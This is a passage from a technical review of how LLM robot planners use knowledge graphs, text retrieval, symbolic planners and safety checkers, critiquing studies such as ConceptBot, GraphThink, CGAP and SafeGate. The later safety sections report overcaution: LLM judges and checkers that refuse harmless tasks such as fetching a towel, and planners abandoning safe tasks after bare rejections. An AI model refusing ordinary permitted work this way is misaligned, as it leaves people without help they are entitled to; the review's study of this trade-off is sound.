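Leanza and colleagues also ran ConceptBot with two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. With the graph, all three models scored within about five points of one another in most categories. DeepSeek-R1 got 86% on toxicity, the same as GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that ConceptNet compensates for differences between models. That may be right, but they never ran the two stronger models without the graph, so DeepSeek-R1 might have scored 86% on toxicity without it.

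ConceptBot's evaluation on SafeAgentBench, which tests whether a planner carries out safe requests and refuses dangerous ones, also lacks a run without the graph. Leanza and colleagues combined the success rate on safe tasks, *s*, and the refusal rate on unsafe ones, *r*, into a harmonic mean, 2*sr*/(*s* + *r*), so a planner that refuses everything scores zero. ConceptBot scored 80%. The next-best system, which puts a separate safety check called ThinkSafe in front of a language-model planner, scored 46%. ThinkSafe improved refusals but rejected too many harmless tasks. ConceptBot strikes a better balance, but without a graph-free run, it's unclear how much of its score comes from ConceptNet and how much from the rest of the design.

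### What a rerun on a 2026 model would decide

The missing experiment is small and would run ConceptBot with a current model on the same 47 requests under three conditions: with no added facts, with ConceptNet's triples, and with triples the model wrote itself.

If the model planned as well without added facts as with ConceptNet, the graph would add nothing on these tasks. If the model's own triples and ConceptNet's improved planning equally, the benefit would come from having the model write out relevant facts before it plans, which doesn't require a graph. ConceptNet would have to outperform both the model's own triples and no added facts to show that it contains facts the model lacks, at least for objects like these. A fairer test would also draw the objects from a source other than ConceptNet, such as a garden centre's stock list.

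The gap on implicit and risk-aware requests has probably closed or nearly closed. GPT-4 Turbo already knew the materials that ConceptNet listed in An and Schubert's sample, and models have improved a great deal since. A gap could remain on toxicity, but a test would have to include species rarer than the jack bean to detect it.

ConceptNet is the wrong source for those rarer cases anyway. The toxicity requests included diazomethane, barium chloride, a venomous snake called the boomslang and the solenodon, a venomous mammal. ConceptNet was not designed as a chemical or zoological reference, and Leanza and colleagues say so about plants and animals. A poison-control database or a manufacturer's safety sheet covers toxicity properly and identifies who is responsible for each entry. That accountability would still be useful if the models' knowledge improved. A gardener who asks why the robot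 threw out the basil can look up the database entry and have it corrected, but can't do that with a model's judgment.

### Facts about this robot

Some robots are common enough that their specifications appear in a model's training data. But most of the facts a planner needs about a robot's body depend on the particular machine, and when a general model lacks them, it tends to plan as if the robot could do what a person can.

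Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They showed the models images of everyday objects, described a robot in a few sentences and asked what it could do with each object. Six of the robots were variations on a cylinder half a metre tall, each with one ability, such as scooping, pushing or cutting. The seventh was a humanoid "with the same capabilities as a human". They scored the answers against human labels using F1, which is 1 for perfect answers and falls with every wrong or missing one. For the humanoid, average F1 was 0.53 for Claude, 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.36 for Gemini. For the other six robots, the best average was Gemini's 0.50.

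Some of this is due to the scoring. For the humanoid, only pushing, picking and lifting counted, so a model got no credit for proposing to throw a tennis ball, though that is a sensible answer. The models proposed far fewer human actions for the cylindrical robots. A sentence telling them that the pushing robot could push things bigger and heavier than itself made their answers for that robot much better than for the humanoid. The models couldn't have known about this ability without being told, and they used the information.

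The models misapplied other sentences in the robot descriptions. The cutting robot's description limited it to paper, plastic and wood, but the models said it could cut a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. The golf ball is arguable, since its cover is often plastic. The lifting robot could raise only things it could get underneath, yet GPT-5 and Claude listed objects lying on the floor. A knowledge graph that repeated these limits in the prompt would probably have failed in the same way, whereas a program that checked each proposed object against them would not.

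ConceptBot contains a simple check of that kind, without an ontology. The code that scores actions includes the gripper's width and lowers the score as an object's width approaches it, regardless of the language model's output. Engineers can also derive many facts about a robot's body from the manufacturer's description files.

### Facts about this house and the people in it

To find a cup inside a closed dishwasher, a robot needs a record of what happened earlier, and a language model keeps no such record between tasks unless software stores it. Dussard and Sarthou also argue for keeping one on practical grounds, since a robot that relies on a language model alone may have to ask repeatedly about things that rarely change.

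*LLM-Empowered Embodied Agent for Memory-Augmented Task Planning in Household Robotics* (2025) tests such a record. The robot answers questions about its past interactions by retrieving relevant entries from a store. After 21 exchanges (about 4,000 tokens), Qwen, the best of the three models, gave valid answers 91.3% of the time with retrieval. Retrieval noticeably improved accuracy even though a history this short fits easily into a prompt. The store held facts that no training could supply, so the result will carry over to better models, whereas ConceptBot's may not. Better models might still not need retrieval as long as the whole history fits in the prompt.

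The same agent also had to tidy up, and its choices received two scores. The strict score counted only the intended place for each object as correct, while the lenient score also counted reasonable alternatives. A model can do well on the lenient score with general knowledge alone. That knowledge is enough to tell that a salt shaker could go in a cupboard, but not that this family leaves it on the table. Such mistakes are hard to catch because the wrong place looks sensible to anyone who doesn't live there.

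Local rules work the same way, though a rule's form doesn't show whether a model already knows it. The rule in Onto-LLM-TAMP that puts crockery down before food is everyday knowledge that a current model very likely has, even though it looks like a house rule. The same ontology could store "The blue plates are for guests" in the same notation, but no model will know that rule until somebody in the house states it.

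## Is a graph a better way to supply facts than text?

Facts about a particular house help a language model only if they are in its prompt. Software can insert every stored fact, fetch the passages of text that best match the request, or fetch a connected part of a graph. In most systems, all three methods give the model text, and it can still fail to use the facts in that text. The methods differ in which facts they supply and how much irrelevant material they include.

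### One request, looked up three ways

Suppose someone asks the robot to "bring the mug Ana used". The household's log contains these two notes among many others:

```
08:10  Ana drank her coffee from the striped mug.
08:45  Ben put the striped mug in the dishwasher.
```

A knowledge graph could hold the same information as triples:

```
ana_1         used         mug_2
mug_2         type         Mug
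mug_2         isInsideOf   dishwasher_1
dishwasher_1  isIn         kitchen_1
```

If the whole store goes into the prompt, the model connects the two notes itself. A current model would do this easily for a day's log. The method gets expensive for a year of notes, but it can work for a single building. OntoPlan did about as well when GPT-4o read the whole scene as when it searched the store.

Text retrieval splits the log into passages, turns each into a vector, and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the request's. The 08:10 note should score well because it mentions both Ana and a mug. A note that Ana prefers her tea in the big mug might also score well. Ben's note doesn't mention Ana, so it could rank below other notes about mugs. If it isn't fetched, the model will have information about which mug to bring but not where it is, and will probably send the robot to the cupboard.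 A second search for "striped mug" could find Ben's note.

Graph retrieval starts at ana_1 and follows the links:

```
SELECT ?m ?place
WHERE { :ana_1  :used        ?m .
        ?m      rdf:type     :Mug .
        ?m      :isInsideOf  ?place }
```

The query returns mug_2 in dishwasher_1, even though the fact about the dishwasher doesn't mention Ana. But it works only because a person or a perception program has already decided that the mug Ana drank from and the mug Ben put away are the same object, which a reader of the text log would have to work out.

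The *used* relation also doesn't record the time, which the written note included, so if Ana used a different mug yesterday, the query returns both. An engineer can fix this by storing each use as an event with its own time, but that requires more triples and a longer query.

### SayPlan: searching a building room by room

Rana and colleagues introduced SayPlan in 2023, when models accepted much shorter prompts than they do now. SayPlan therefore has the model search a building's scene graph, which is a hierarchy of floors, rooms, furniture and objects. At first the prompt contains only the top of the hierarchy. The model can expand a room, which adds its contents to the prompt, and collapse it again if nothing in it is useful. Once the model has found what it needs, it writes a plan and uses feedback from a simulator to correct errors, such as trying to take a mug from a closed dishwasher.

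This makes good use of general knowledge, since a model looking for a mug will expand the kitchen before the bathroom. But it wouldn't be enough to find Ana's mug, because a graph of the building's layout doesn't link people to the things they have used. The model might expand the kitchen, find four mugs, and have no basis for choosing one. A graph helps with a request only if it stores the relation the request depends on.

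Letting the model direct the search also adds new ways to fail. In Nam and colleagues' comparison, invalid search commands were the main reason SayPlan returned no plan.

### What the robot studies changed besides the graph

The largest reported gap between graph and text comes from *GraphThink* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows household instructions. Each node in the planner's central graph is one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an object or heating it, and an arrow links two subtasks if the robot can do one straight after the other. This graph contains no facts about the house. GraphThink writes it into the prompt, uses it to reward the model during training, and checks finished plans against it. A separate scene graph helps the robot replan.

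When the team replaced this planner with an untrained copy of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, plus ordinary retrieval, success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 69% to 42%. That is a loss of 27 points, but the replacement had lost the training as well as the graph. A further test scored the plans alone and removed one part at a time:

| GraphThink's planner | Correct plans, unfamiliar rooms | Correct plans, longer tasks |
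|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97% | 90% |
| Without the final check | 95% | 86% |
| Without the graph in the prompt | 74% | 41% |
| Without the training | 53% | 34% |

In the last row, the model planned correctly only about half the time, even with the graph in its prompt and the check on its plans, so training probably explains much of the 27-point gap. The third row exaggerates the value of having the graph in the prompt, because that model had learned to plan with it there. A model trained without the graph in its prompt scored 83% in unfamiliar rooms, against 95% for one trained with it, when neither had the final check. That 12-point difference is a fairer estimate. But the model without the graph received no rules in its prompt, rather than the same rules written as sentences, so this comparison doesn't test a graph against text.

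Li and colleagues also compared GraphThink with GPT-5.2, a much larger model, which used ordinary retrieval. On tasks of 12 subtasks, GraphThink got 81% right and GPT-5.2 got 22%. But the scoring rejected any plan that broke the task graph, and GraphThink had been trained to satisfy that graph. The difference almost disappeared on two sets of tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. A version of GraphThink trained in that simulator scored 93% and 89%, and GPT-5.2 with retrieval scored 92% and 89%.

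A graph can also help a robot find useful experience. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) describes GiG, a planner for a simulated kitchen where the robot makes sandwiches and burgers. GiG represents each situation as a scene graph, and a small neural network turns that graph into a vector. GiG then finds the closest situation in a bank of 50 successful runs and shows the model what the robot did next.

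The open-weight model Qwen3-235B solved 95 of 100 tasks when given only these past successes. It solved 97 with the full system, which adds a warning when the robot returns to an earlier state and a preview of what each possible action would do. With only the warning, it solved 90. It solved 74 with ReAct, a widely used method that has none of these parts and in which the model alternates between acting and reading the result.

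The result of 95 is good evidence for retrieving past successes but much weaker evidence for graphs, because no variant retrieved the same runs by text similarity. The stored runs also came from stronger planning than the 95 suggests, since the team used the warning and the preview to collect good examples. The benefit also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct and GiG both solved 92 tasks, and adding past runs lowered GiG's total to 90. In a harder version of the kitchen, where food cooks while the robot does something else, past runs raised DeepSeek-R1 from 59 to 86 but made no difference to Gemini.

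For ALFWorld, a text game set in households, the team left out past runs because the game places objects at random, so old solutions would transfer poorly. Real homes are only partly like this, since mugs move around but the oven stays in place.

*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a graph against text, though in a two-dimensional survival game called Crafter rather than on a robot. A language model suggests the next three subgoals, and a separately trained agent tries to carry them out. Another language model built a graph of prerequisites from the paper describing the game and part of its source code. For example, the agent needs both wood and a table to make a wooden sword, while either a wooden or a stone sword is enough to defeat a zombie.

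After a million training steps, the full system scored 17.6 (standard deviation 1.2) on a measure that combines success rates on 22 achievements. A version that retrieved passages of text instead of using the graph scored 15.8 (standard deviation 1.4), a modest difference. The text version also lacked a second store, which described the things in the game. The full system scored 16.4 without that store, only 0.6 above the text version, and 14.8 without the graph, which is below the text version.

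The software also wrote the whole prerequisite graph into every prompt, as sentences, while the text version received only passages that matched what the agent could see. An agent next to a tree would get passages about trees, but might not get the one about needing a table. A complete list of prerequisites in plain English might have done as well as the graph. Robot designers would also struggle to copy the method, because a real kitchen has no source code from which to build the graph.

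### Questions that depend on several facts

Question-answering researchers have compared the two kinds of retrieval more carefully. Text retrieval splits a collection of documents into passages, while GraphRAG usually uses a language model to extract entities and relations from the documents and build a graph. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) ran several systems with the same passage length, number of retrieved items and models for writing the answers.

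The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MultiHop-RAG, a test in which most answers require more than one document. HippoRAG 2 uses its graph to choose passages, then gives the model their original text. The next system retrieves summaries of large clusters in the graph, and the last retrieves bare triples.

| Type of question | Text retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | Cluster summaries | Triples only |
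|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 92 | 92 | 89 | 56 |
| Comparison | 58 | 58 | 64 | 23 |
| Time | 31 | 50 | 53 | 19 |
| Unanswerable from the documents | 96 | 86 | 19 | 99 |
| All | 67 | 70 | 64 | 41 |

Graph retrieval's clearest gain is on questions about time. On Natural Questions, where one passage usually contains the answer, text retrieval had an F1 score of 65 and HippoRAG 2 had 61. On HotpotQA, which requires several facts, text retrieval scored 60 and HippoRAG 2 scored 63. Giving the model the results of both kinds of retrieval often worked better than either alone.

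Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, using a new test they built from old novels and medical guidelines. On simple facts from the novels, HippoRAG 2 and text retrieval both scored about 60%. On questions that link facts from different places, HippoRAG 2 scored 53% and text retrieval 43%. The original HippoRAG scored only 39% on those questions, so using a graph did not always improve on text retrieval.

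Bare triples did worst in both of Han and colleagues' F1 tests, partly because much of the information was missing from the graph. Only about 66% of the answers in Natural Questions and HotpotQA appeared in it as entities, so no retrieval method can recover the other third from the triples alone.

Extraction also adds false facts. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which an extraction program can turn into a triple stating that he did. Zhuang and colleagues also measured how relevant the retrieved material was to the question on the medical part of the test by Xiang and colleagues. Graph methods such as HippoRAG and LightRAG scored between 36.9% and 54.6%, while plain text retrieval scored 62.9%. The graph methods found somewhat more of the needed evidence but also retrieved more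 unneeded material. Zhuang and colleagues blame incorrect and inconsistent relations, and their own system links only entities, sentences and passages, leaving the relations in the original wording.

On the novels, however, the graph-based HippoRAG 2 retrieved slightly more relevant material than text retrieval did for all four types of question that Xiang and colleagues tested. Its prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, close to the 880 for text retrieval, while Microsoft's GraphRAG used tens of thousands.

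### The judge preferred whichever answer came first

Some earlier papers reported much larger gains from graphs, measured by asking a language model which of two answers to the same question was better. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested that method by comparing LightRAG with itself. A fair judge should have rated the two sets of answers about equally, but GPT-4o-mini preferred one set 90% of the time because its answers were longer and came first in the prompt.

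After the researchers corrected for order, a difference in length of only 25 tokens between answers of about 200 tokens was enough to produce a gap of more than 50 points in the win rate. Repeating the same comparison could also change the winner. Many of the questions had little to do with the documents. One set, supposedly about a Harry Potter novel, asked how to predict box-office success.

Zeng and colleagues wrote questions that the documents could answer, matched the lengths of the answers, showed each pair in both orders and repeated the comparison 25 times. On a collection of agricultural textbooks, LightRAG's win rate against plain text retrieval fell from the 67% originally reported to 39%, and text retrieval came out slightly ahead overall. Part of the drop occurred because the new procedure allows ties. The best graph method, FastGraphRAG, still beat text retrieval, but by less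 than ten points. Han and colleagues also found that the order of the answers affected GPT-4o's judgments of summaries, and GPT-5.4's to a lesser degree. The gains in their question-answering tests are more trustworthy because they scored those answers against known correct ones.

### Triples as words

A reasoner treats the name of a relation as an arbitrary symbol. If an engineer renames *isInsideOf* to *r17* everywhere, every query still returns the same objects. A language model, however, reads the name as words, so it has to work out from *used* that Ana is the user and the mug is the thing used. It could easily reverse a less obvious relation, such as *supports* between a tray and a cup.

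When Han and colleagues added the source text to the retrieved triples, F1 rose from 34 to 50 on Natural Questions and from 25 to 43 on HotpotQA. The triples had left out useful information, but the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of the extra facts in the text. Corrêa and colleagues' planning test is better evidence on wording, although it used PDDL instead of triples. Replacing names with random strings hurt GPT-5 much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so sensitivity to wording varies a lot between models.

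A cautious engineer would therefore give relations clear English names, or store a sentence with each rule, as Onto-LLM-TAMP does. The sentence can also preserve a condition that won't fit into a single triple. In Zhuang and colleagues' example, "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe", a triple would probably record the running but omit Rachel's reluctance.

Writing triples out as text also takes up space in the prompt, because an entity may have a hundred neighbours in the graph, most of them irrelevant to the question. *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) instead uses a trained program to compress an entity's neighbourhood into a few vectors, which go into the language model alongside the vectors for the words of the prompt. A single vector improved the model's recall of facts more than written-out triples did and took up 130 times less of the prompt.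 The test used the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019 that knows very little, so a current model might gain far less. An engineer also can't read the vector to see which fact misled the robot, so the method gives up one of the main attractions of a knowledge graph.

### From documents to houses

The finding about questions that link several facts is the most likely to apply to robots, because such questions have the same form whether the facts come from novels or from a kitchen. "Bring the mug Ana used" is an example. "Bring the striped mug" needs only one fact, so text retrieval should handle it about as well as a graph.

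These extraction errors apply only partly to robots. A robot's graph often comes from a building plan, a simulator or an engineer, so it need not lose a third of the answers. Cameras introduce errors of their own, and people also give robots information in ordinary sentences. If someone says "Don't use the cracked mug for Ana" and the software stores a triple that simply links Ana to the cracked mug, the "don't" is lost, which is the same mistake as in the Einstein example.

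Houses also change, unlike the documents in these tests. A log keeps every place the striped mug has been, so a request for the mug can match last week's note as well as this morning's. A graph can delete the old location when it adds the new one. In a test that randomly added or removed objects in the robot's observations every five steps, the success rate of GiG, which uses a graph, stayed at 93%, while that of ReAct, which keeps the full history in its prompt, fell from 74% to 62%. A text file with one line per object, overwritten after each move, would have much of the same advantage.

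The unanswerable questions are like requests to a robot for things that aren't there. The system that retrieved cluster summaries recognised only 19% of them as unanswerable. A household robot that made the same mistake could fetch the wrong mug. Exact queries are safer here because, if no triple links Ana to a mug, the SPARQL query above returns nothing and the software can ask the user instead of guessing. But the model has to write the query correctly, and models in the MIT study by Ray and colleagues often failed to. ConceptBot's similarity filter doesn't need a written query, but it can let through facts that only share a topic with the request.

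The small amount of data in a single home probably favours text over a graph. Zeng and colleagues found that the advantage of graph methods generally grew with the size of the collection, and their collections ranged from 6 to 143 megabytes. The 19,394 triples that OntoPlan's reasoner produced for one house would come to roughly one megabyte if written out. Years of household history would be larger, and the closest test of that is LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. Han and colleagues found that HippoRAG 2 scored 0.52 on LoCoMo and text retrieval scored 0.51, but HippoRAG 2 used three and a half times as many tokens.

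## Does a plan need a symbolic planner or checker?

Retrieval can put the right facts in the prompt, but the system must still turn them into a plan that works. The language model can write the plan alone, or a program can check the model's plan. The model can also write a program that does the planning, or leave the search to a symbolic planner.

### Four arrangements

The four differ most in what they guarantee about the plan.

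| Arrangement | What it guarantees | Cost of each request | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plans alone | Nothing | A model call, longer for harder problems | The plan looks sound but breaks at some step |
| The model plans and a validator accepts or rejects | Every accepted plan is valid | One or more model calls and a quick check | The model runs out of attempts |
| The model writes a program that plans | Every returned plan is valid, if a wrapper restricts the program to permitted actions | Some processor time, once the program exists | The program wanders and never reaches the goal |
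| A symbolic planner searches | Every returned plan is valid, and an exhausted search proves that none exists | Processor time, which can grow exponentially | The search runs out of time or memory |

All the guarantees require someone to write action definitions and record the starting state in machine-readable form. A model planning alone needs neither, which is its main advantage, but its bad plans look much like its good ones. This is often tolerable for a household robot, which can open the cupboard and carry on if it reaches for a cup and finds the door shut.

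Once the formal files exist, a validator is easy to add because it only has to step through one plan. But it can't show that a request is impossible, since a language model that has produced ten invalid plans might still produce a valid one. A symbolic planner can show this if it examines every state the robot could reach and none satisfies the goal. The robot can then tell the user that, according to its records, the request can't be done.

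### What a valid plan guarantees

If a validator finds that every precondition holds in turn and that the plan ends at the goal, the plan will reach the goal in practice as long as the recorded starting state is correct, the action definitions are accurate for the real robot and its surroundings, and nobody else moves things in the meantime. The last condition is needed because the formula for *s′* lets only the robot's actions change the state.

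Much depends on the conditions each action requires. In the usual kitchen plan, for example, an engineer might define *placeOn* to require only that the robot is holding the object.

| Step | The validator's state | The kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| open(cupboard_1) | The cupboard is open | The cupboard is open |
| pick(cup_3, cupboard_1) | The robot holds cup_3 | The robot holds cup_3 |
| placeOn(cup_3, table_1) | cup_3 is on table_1, so the robot has reached the goal | Last night's dishes cover the table, and the cup tips off the rim of a plate and breaks |

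The plan is valid and the starting state contains no false facts, but the action definition wrongly omits that putting a cup down requires clear space. A symbolic planner would have returned the same plan because it uses the same definition. The engineer can add a precondition hasSpace(table_1), but a camera or a person then has to keep that fact up to date. A model that saw the table through a camera might have moved a plate first, but without any guarantee.

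### Programs that models write

A model that plans each request from scratch has to repeat its computation every time. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) instead had models write a Python program for each PDDL domain, then ran it on every problem in the domain. The prompt contained the domain file, two small problems and a finished example program for a simple domain in which a robot carries balls between two rooms.

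The experiments used two kinds of program. A *policy* receives the current state and the list of actions whose preconditions hold, and picks one. A *value function* estimates how far a state is from the goal, and an ordinary search uses the estimates to decide which state to explore next.

The policy's guarantee comes from a wrapper around the model's code. If the code crashes or picks an action that isn't permitted, the wrapper picks a random permitted action instead. Every step is therefore permitted, and the software returns a plan only when it has reached the goal, so any plan it returns is valid even if the code is poor. But a poor policy may never reach the goal. Search with a value function will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and a finite number of states, because bad estimates only slow it down.

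Chen and colleagues tested both on 900 problems from ten domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each. The policies solved 563, the symbolic planner LAMA solved 557, and search with value functions solved 397. The policies' results were close to all or nothing, with all 90 problems solved in six of the domains, including Blocksworld and Transport, and none in Floortile or Sokoban. A program either contains a method that works at any size or doesn't, and small practice problems are often enough to tell which. Using ten such problems per domain to choose between the policy alone and a search that combined the policy with the value function raised the total to 630. The models were from early 2025, and newer ones would probably write working programs for more of the domains.

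In Transport, the policies' plans sometimes had 100 times the plan cost of LAMA's, because the code picked unnecessary actions at random and then undid them. A robot would have to carry out all of these actions. Software could safely shorten such a plan by deleting the actions between two visits to the same state, but this wouldn't remove a detour that never repeats a state.

This arrangement could suit a home robot, since a finished program can run on the robot's own computer. However, the problems within each test domain all have the same kind of goal, such as delivering packages. Household requests vary far more, and a policy written for tidying might not work for cooking.

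Chen and colleagues also replaced every name in the PDDL files with a meaningless symbol, so that (at dog kitchen) became (p2 o1 o3). Value functions written from these files solved at least three more problems than those written from the originals in three domains, and at least three fewer in two. Policies improved in one domain, got worse in two (Blocksworld and Satellite), and still solved every problem in three. The researchers can't explain the improvements and ask for more experiments. Some are probably due to chance, since the team kept the best of a small batch of programs each time. The results are still evidence against the idea that models can plan only when they recognise the words, and they fit the small drop in Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance with random names.

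### Replacing the search with a model call

OntoPlan's ablation removed the planner together with several other parts, so it couldn't isolate the value of the planner's search. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, October 2026) reports a cleaner test, but on assistants that call software tools, such as weather services and phone settings, rather than on robots.

Their system, CGAP, converts a catalogue of tools into a PDDL domain. A tool's required inputs become preconditions, and its outputs become effects. Suppose a user wants forecasts for Paris and Nice next Monday and for Nice on Tuesday. A language model writes three goals, one per forecast. Each forecast needs coordinates and a date, so the planner puts a city lookup and a date lookup first. Lookup results aren't available during planning, so the planner's state records only that some coordinates are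 available, not which city they belong to. The plan therefore has five steps, although the request takes seven calls. As the plan runs, the model proposes the missing lookups for Nice and for Tuesday, and a program accepts each one only if the rest of the plan stays valid.

In the ablation, Shrestha and colleagues replaced each search with a call to a model, which received the same goals, state and actions and returned a list of steps. A validator checked the list and allowed one repair. Everything else stayed the same, so the ablation compares a symbolic planner with a model whose plans a validator checks.

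With two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B, the search did better on all five measures from four benchmarks, by 4.4 to 16.8 points. With GPT-5 mini, the difference ranged from −0.1 to 4.8 points and was clear on only one benchmark, ToolSandbox. The share of user turns that ended in an invalid plan also fell, from 23% for gpt-oss-20b to 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. Invalid plans explained only part of the difference. On tasks where gpt-oss-20b never produced one, the search still led by 9.8 points, partly because the model's plans contained extra or badly ordered steps.

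ToolSandbox includes scenarios in which one setting affects another tool, so that sending a message, for example, requires mobile service to be on. The researchers wrote these dependencies by hand. Here are the scores of gpt-oss-20b on those scenarios:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Model calls tools one at a time, without the dependency rules | 62.8 |
| CGAP with a model writing the plan | 70.7 |
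| Model calls tools one at a time, with the rules as notes in the prompt | 79.6 |
| CGAP with a simpler planner that ignores what actions undo | 89.5 |
| CGAP with full search | 98.4 |

Putting the rules in the prompt as advice added 16.8 points, and using the same rules inside a planner added a good deal more. Some of the remaining gap comes from CGAP's other checks, such as tracing every argument to a source, which the plain agent lacked. The two planners shared those checks, so the 8.9-point difference between them comes from tracking what actions undo, such as when one call switches off a setting that a later call needs. On the other three benchmarks, where the PDDL model contained no such effects, the simpler planner did about as well as the search.

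That last comparison probably transfers to robots, and more strongly, because household actions constantly undo conditions that later actions may need. Picking up a cup, for example, means the hand is no longer free. A planner that ignored this would have a one-handed robot pick up a cup and then a plate. The shrinking gain with GPT-5 mini should transfer too, because it agrees with the results of Corrêa and colleagues. Today's largest models would probably gain even less from a planner on problems this short.

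Neither the size of the gains nor the ease of building the domain will transfer to robots. The declaration of a robot skill such as *pick* doesn't include the condition that the door must be open, so someone has to add it, as the researchers did for the phone settings. A wrong city lookup also does almost no harm, whereas a robot may not be able to undo a wrong movement. With gpt-oss-20b, the full system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

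CGAP can also report that no plan exists, but Shrestha and colleagues note that this result holds "only for the compiled model". If the catalogue omits one of a tool's outputs, the planner may report that a feasible request has no plan. A robot's planner would make the same mistake if its records omitted a cup.

### Safety rules as advice and as constraint

A plan that works 98% of the time is good enough for most household tasks, because the robot can try again. But a safety rule, such as never heating metal in a microwave, has to hold every time, and putting it in the prompt doesn't guarantee that. A fair test of a checker has to count wrongly refused tasks as well as unsafe actions, because a checker that refused every task would allow no unsafe actions.

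*Safety Control of Service Robots with LLMs and Embodied Knowledge Graphs* (Qi, Kyebambo and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to enforce rules with a knowledge graph. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then turned it into queries to a graph database to check, for example, that the cup was on the kitchen table and that no obstacle blocked the path to it. The paper reports four safety violations for this system and 8 to 14 for each of seven others. The others included GPT-3 and BERT, a 2018 language model that can't sensibly write plans. None was GPT-4 without the graph, so the comparison can't show what the graph contributed. Because GPT-4 also wrote the queries that checked its own plan, a badly written query could let a bad plan through.

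Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, ran the missing comparison by giving the same ontology to a model as text and to a reasoner as binding rules. The ontology has 114 axioms, most of them drawn from kitchen-safety documents. One defines a dangerous situation as a class:

```
UnsafeMicrowaveUsage ≡ Microwave ⊓ ∃hasState.On
        ⊓ ∃contains.(PhysicalObject ⊓ ∃hasMaterial.Metal)
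```

Suppose the plan is to heat soup by putting its pot in the microwave. The checker applies each step to a copy of the scene record and runs the reasoner on the result. The first six steps pass, and the seventh switches on the microwave. The record doesn't give the pot's material, but another axiom is that all pots are metal, so the reasoner classifies the microwave as unsafe. The software reports the step, the rule and the facts that triggered it, and the language model revises its plan to pour the soup into a glass bowl. If a material is unknown, the checker can ask the user, which is a good use of the open-world assumption. However, the axiom about pots would also stop the robot from heating food in a ceramic pot.

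The team tested this on 210 simulated kitchen tasks with Gemini 2.5 as the planner. They adapted the tasks from SafeAgentBench, which the ConceptBot paper also used, but the two papers' results aren't comparable because of the edits and different scoring.

| Use of the safety rules | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
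| All rules in the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Enforced, with a bare rejection | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Enforced, with an explanation | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Writing the rules in the prompt removed most of the hazards, leaving 0.9%, or about two plans if the rate covers all 210 tasks. Enforcing the rules removed those too, which matters for a robot that works in a kitchen every day. When rejections came without an explanation, the model gave up on a third of the safe tasks. Adding an explanation brought wrong refusals back to the level of the prompted version and raised completion above it. The check takes one to two seconds per step, or about three seconds for a whole plan when the steps are checked in parallel. That is acceptable before a robot starts to move, but too slow for reacting to a spill.

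With Qwen-72B, a weaker planner, enforcement cut hazardous plans from 11.0% to 1.3%, not to zero. Some plans must therefore have bypassed the checker, or the scoring must have counted hazards that its rules did not cover. The choice of rules also made a large difference. When the checker had only the rules from the safety documents, 11.0% of plans were hazardous, almost as many as with no rules. With only the hand-written common-sense rules, 1.0% were. The documents covered dangers such as mixing chemicals, which the benchmark hardly tests.

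Wu and colleagues also corrected the scene records by hand before these tests. Their vision pipeline was 76.3% accurate on a separate set of scenes. If it records a metal bowl as glass, the reasoner will approve heating it in the microwave.

### How enforcement goes wrong

Hand-written rules miss whatever their writers didn't think of, as Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. Their system, SafeGate, tries to combine a language model's breadth with a program's strictness. The model first lists possible hazards in the command, the room and the person's condition. A program then matches each hazard to a human-written template that states how to prevent it. The program rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, asks the user if a hazard has no template or important information is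 missing, and otherwise accepts the command.

The evaluation compared SafeGate with two systems that enforce formal constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two models that simply judged each command. The 230 test commands included 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones.

| | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, judging directly | 51.8% | 0% |
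| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging directly | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

The models that judged directly were safe mostly because they blocked so many ordinary tasks, even fetching a towel. Newer models would probably do better. The constraint systems had the opposite fault of allowing too much. "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no rule, but it may be dangerous if nobody knows what is in the bottle, and SELP accepted all ten commands of this kind in a simulation. The comparison is a little unfair to SELP, which assumes that the command itself is safe, as Obi and colleagues acknowledge.

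SafeGate's program always makes the same decision for the same list of hazards, but a language model produces that list, and the program can't act on a hazard the model leaves out. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, where asking was the right response, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

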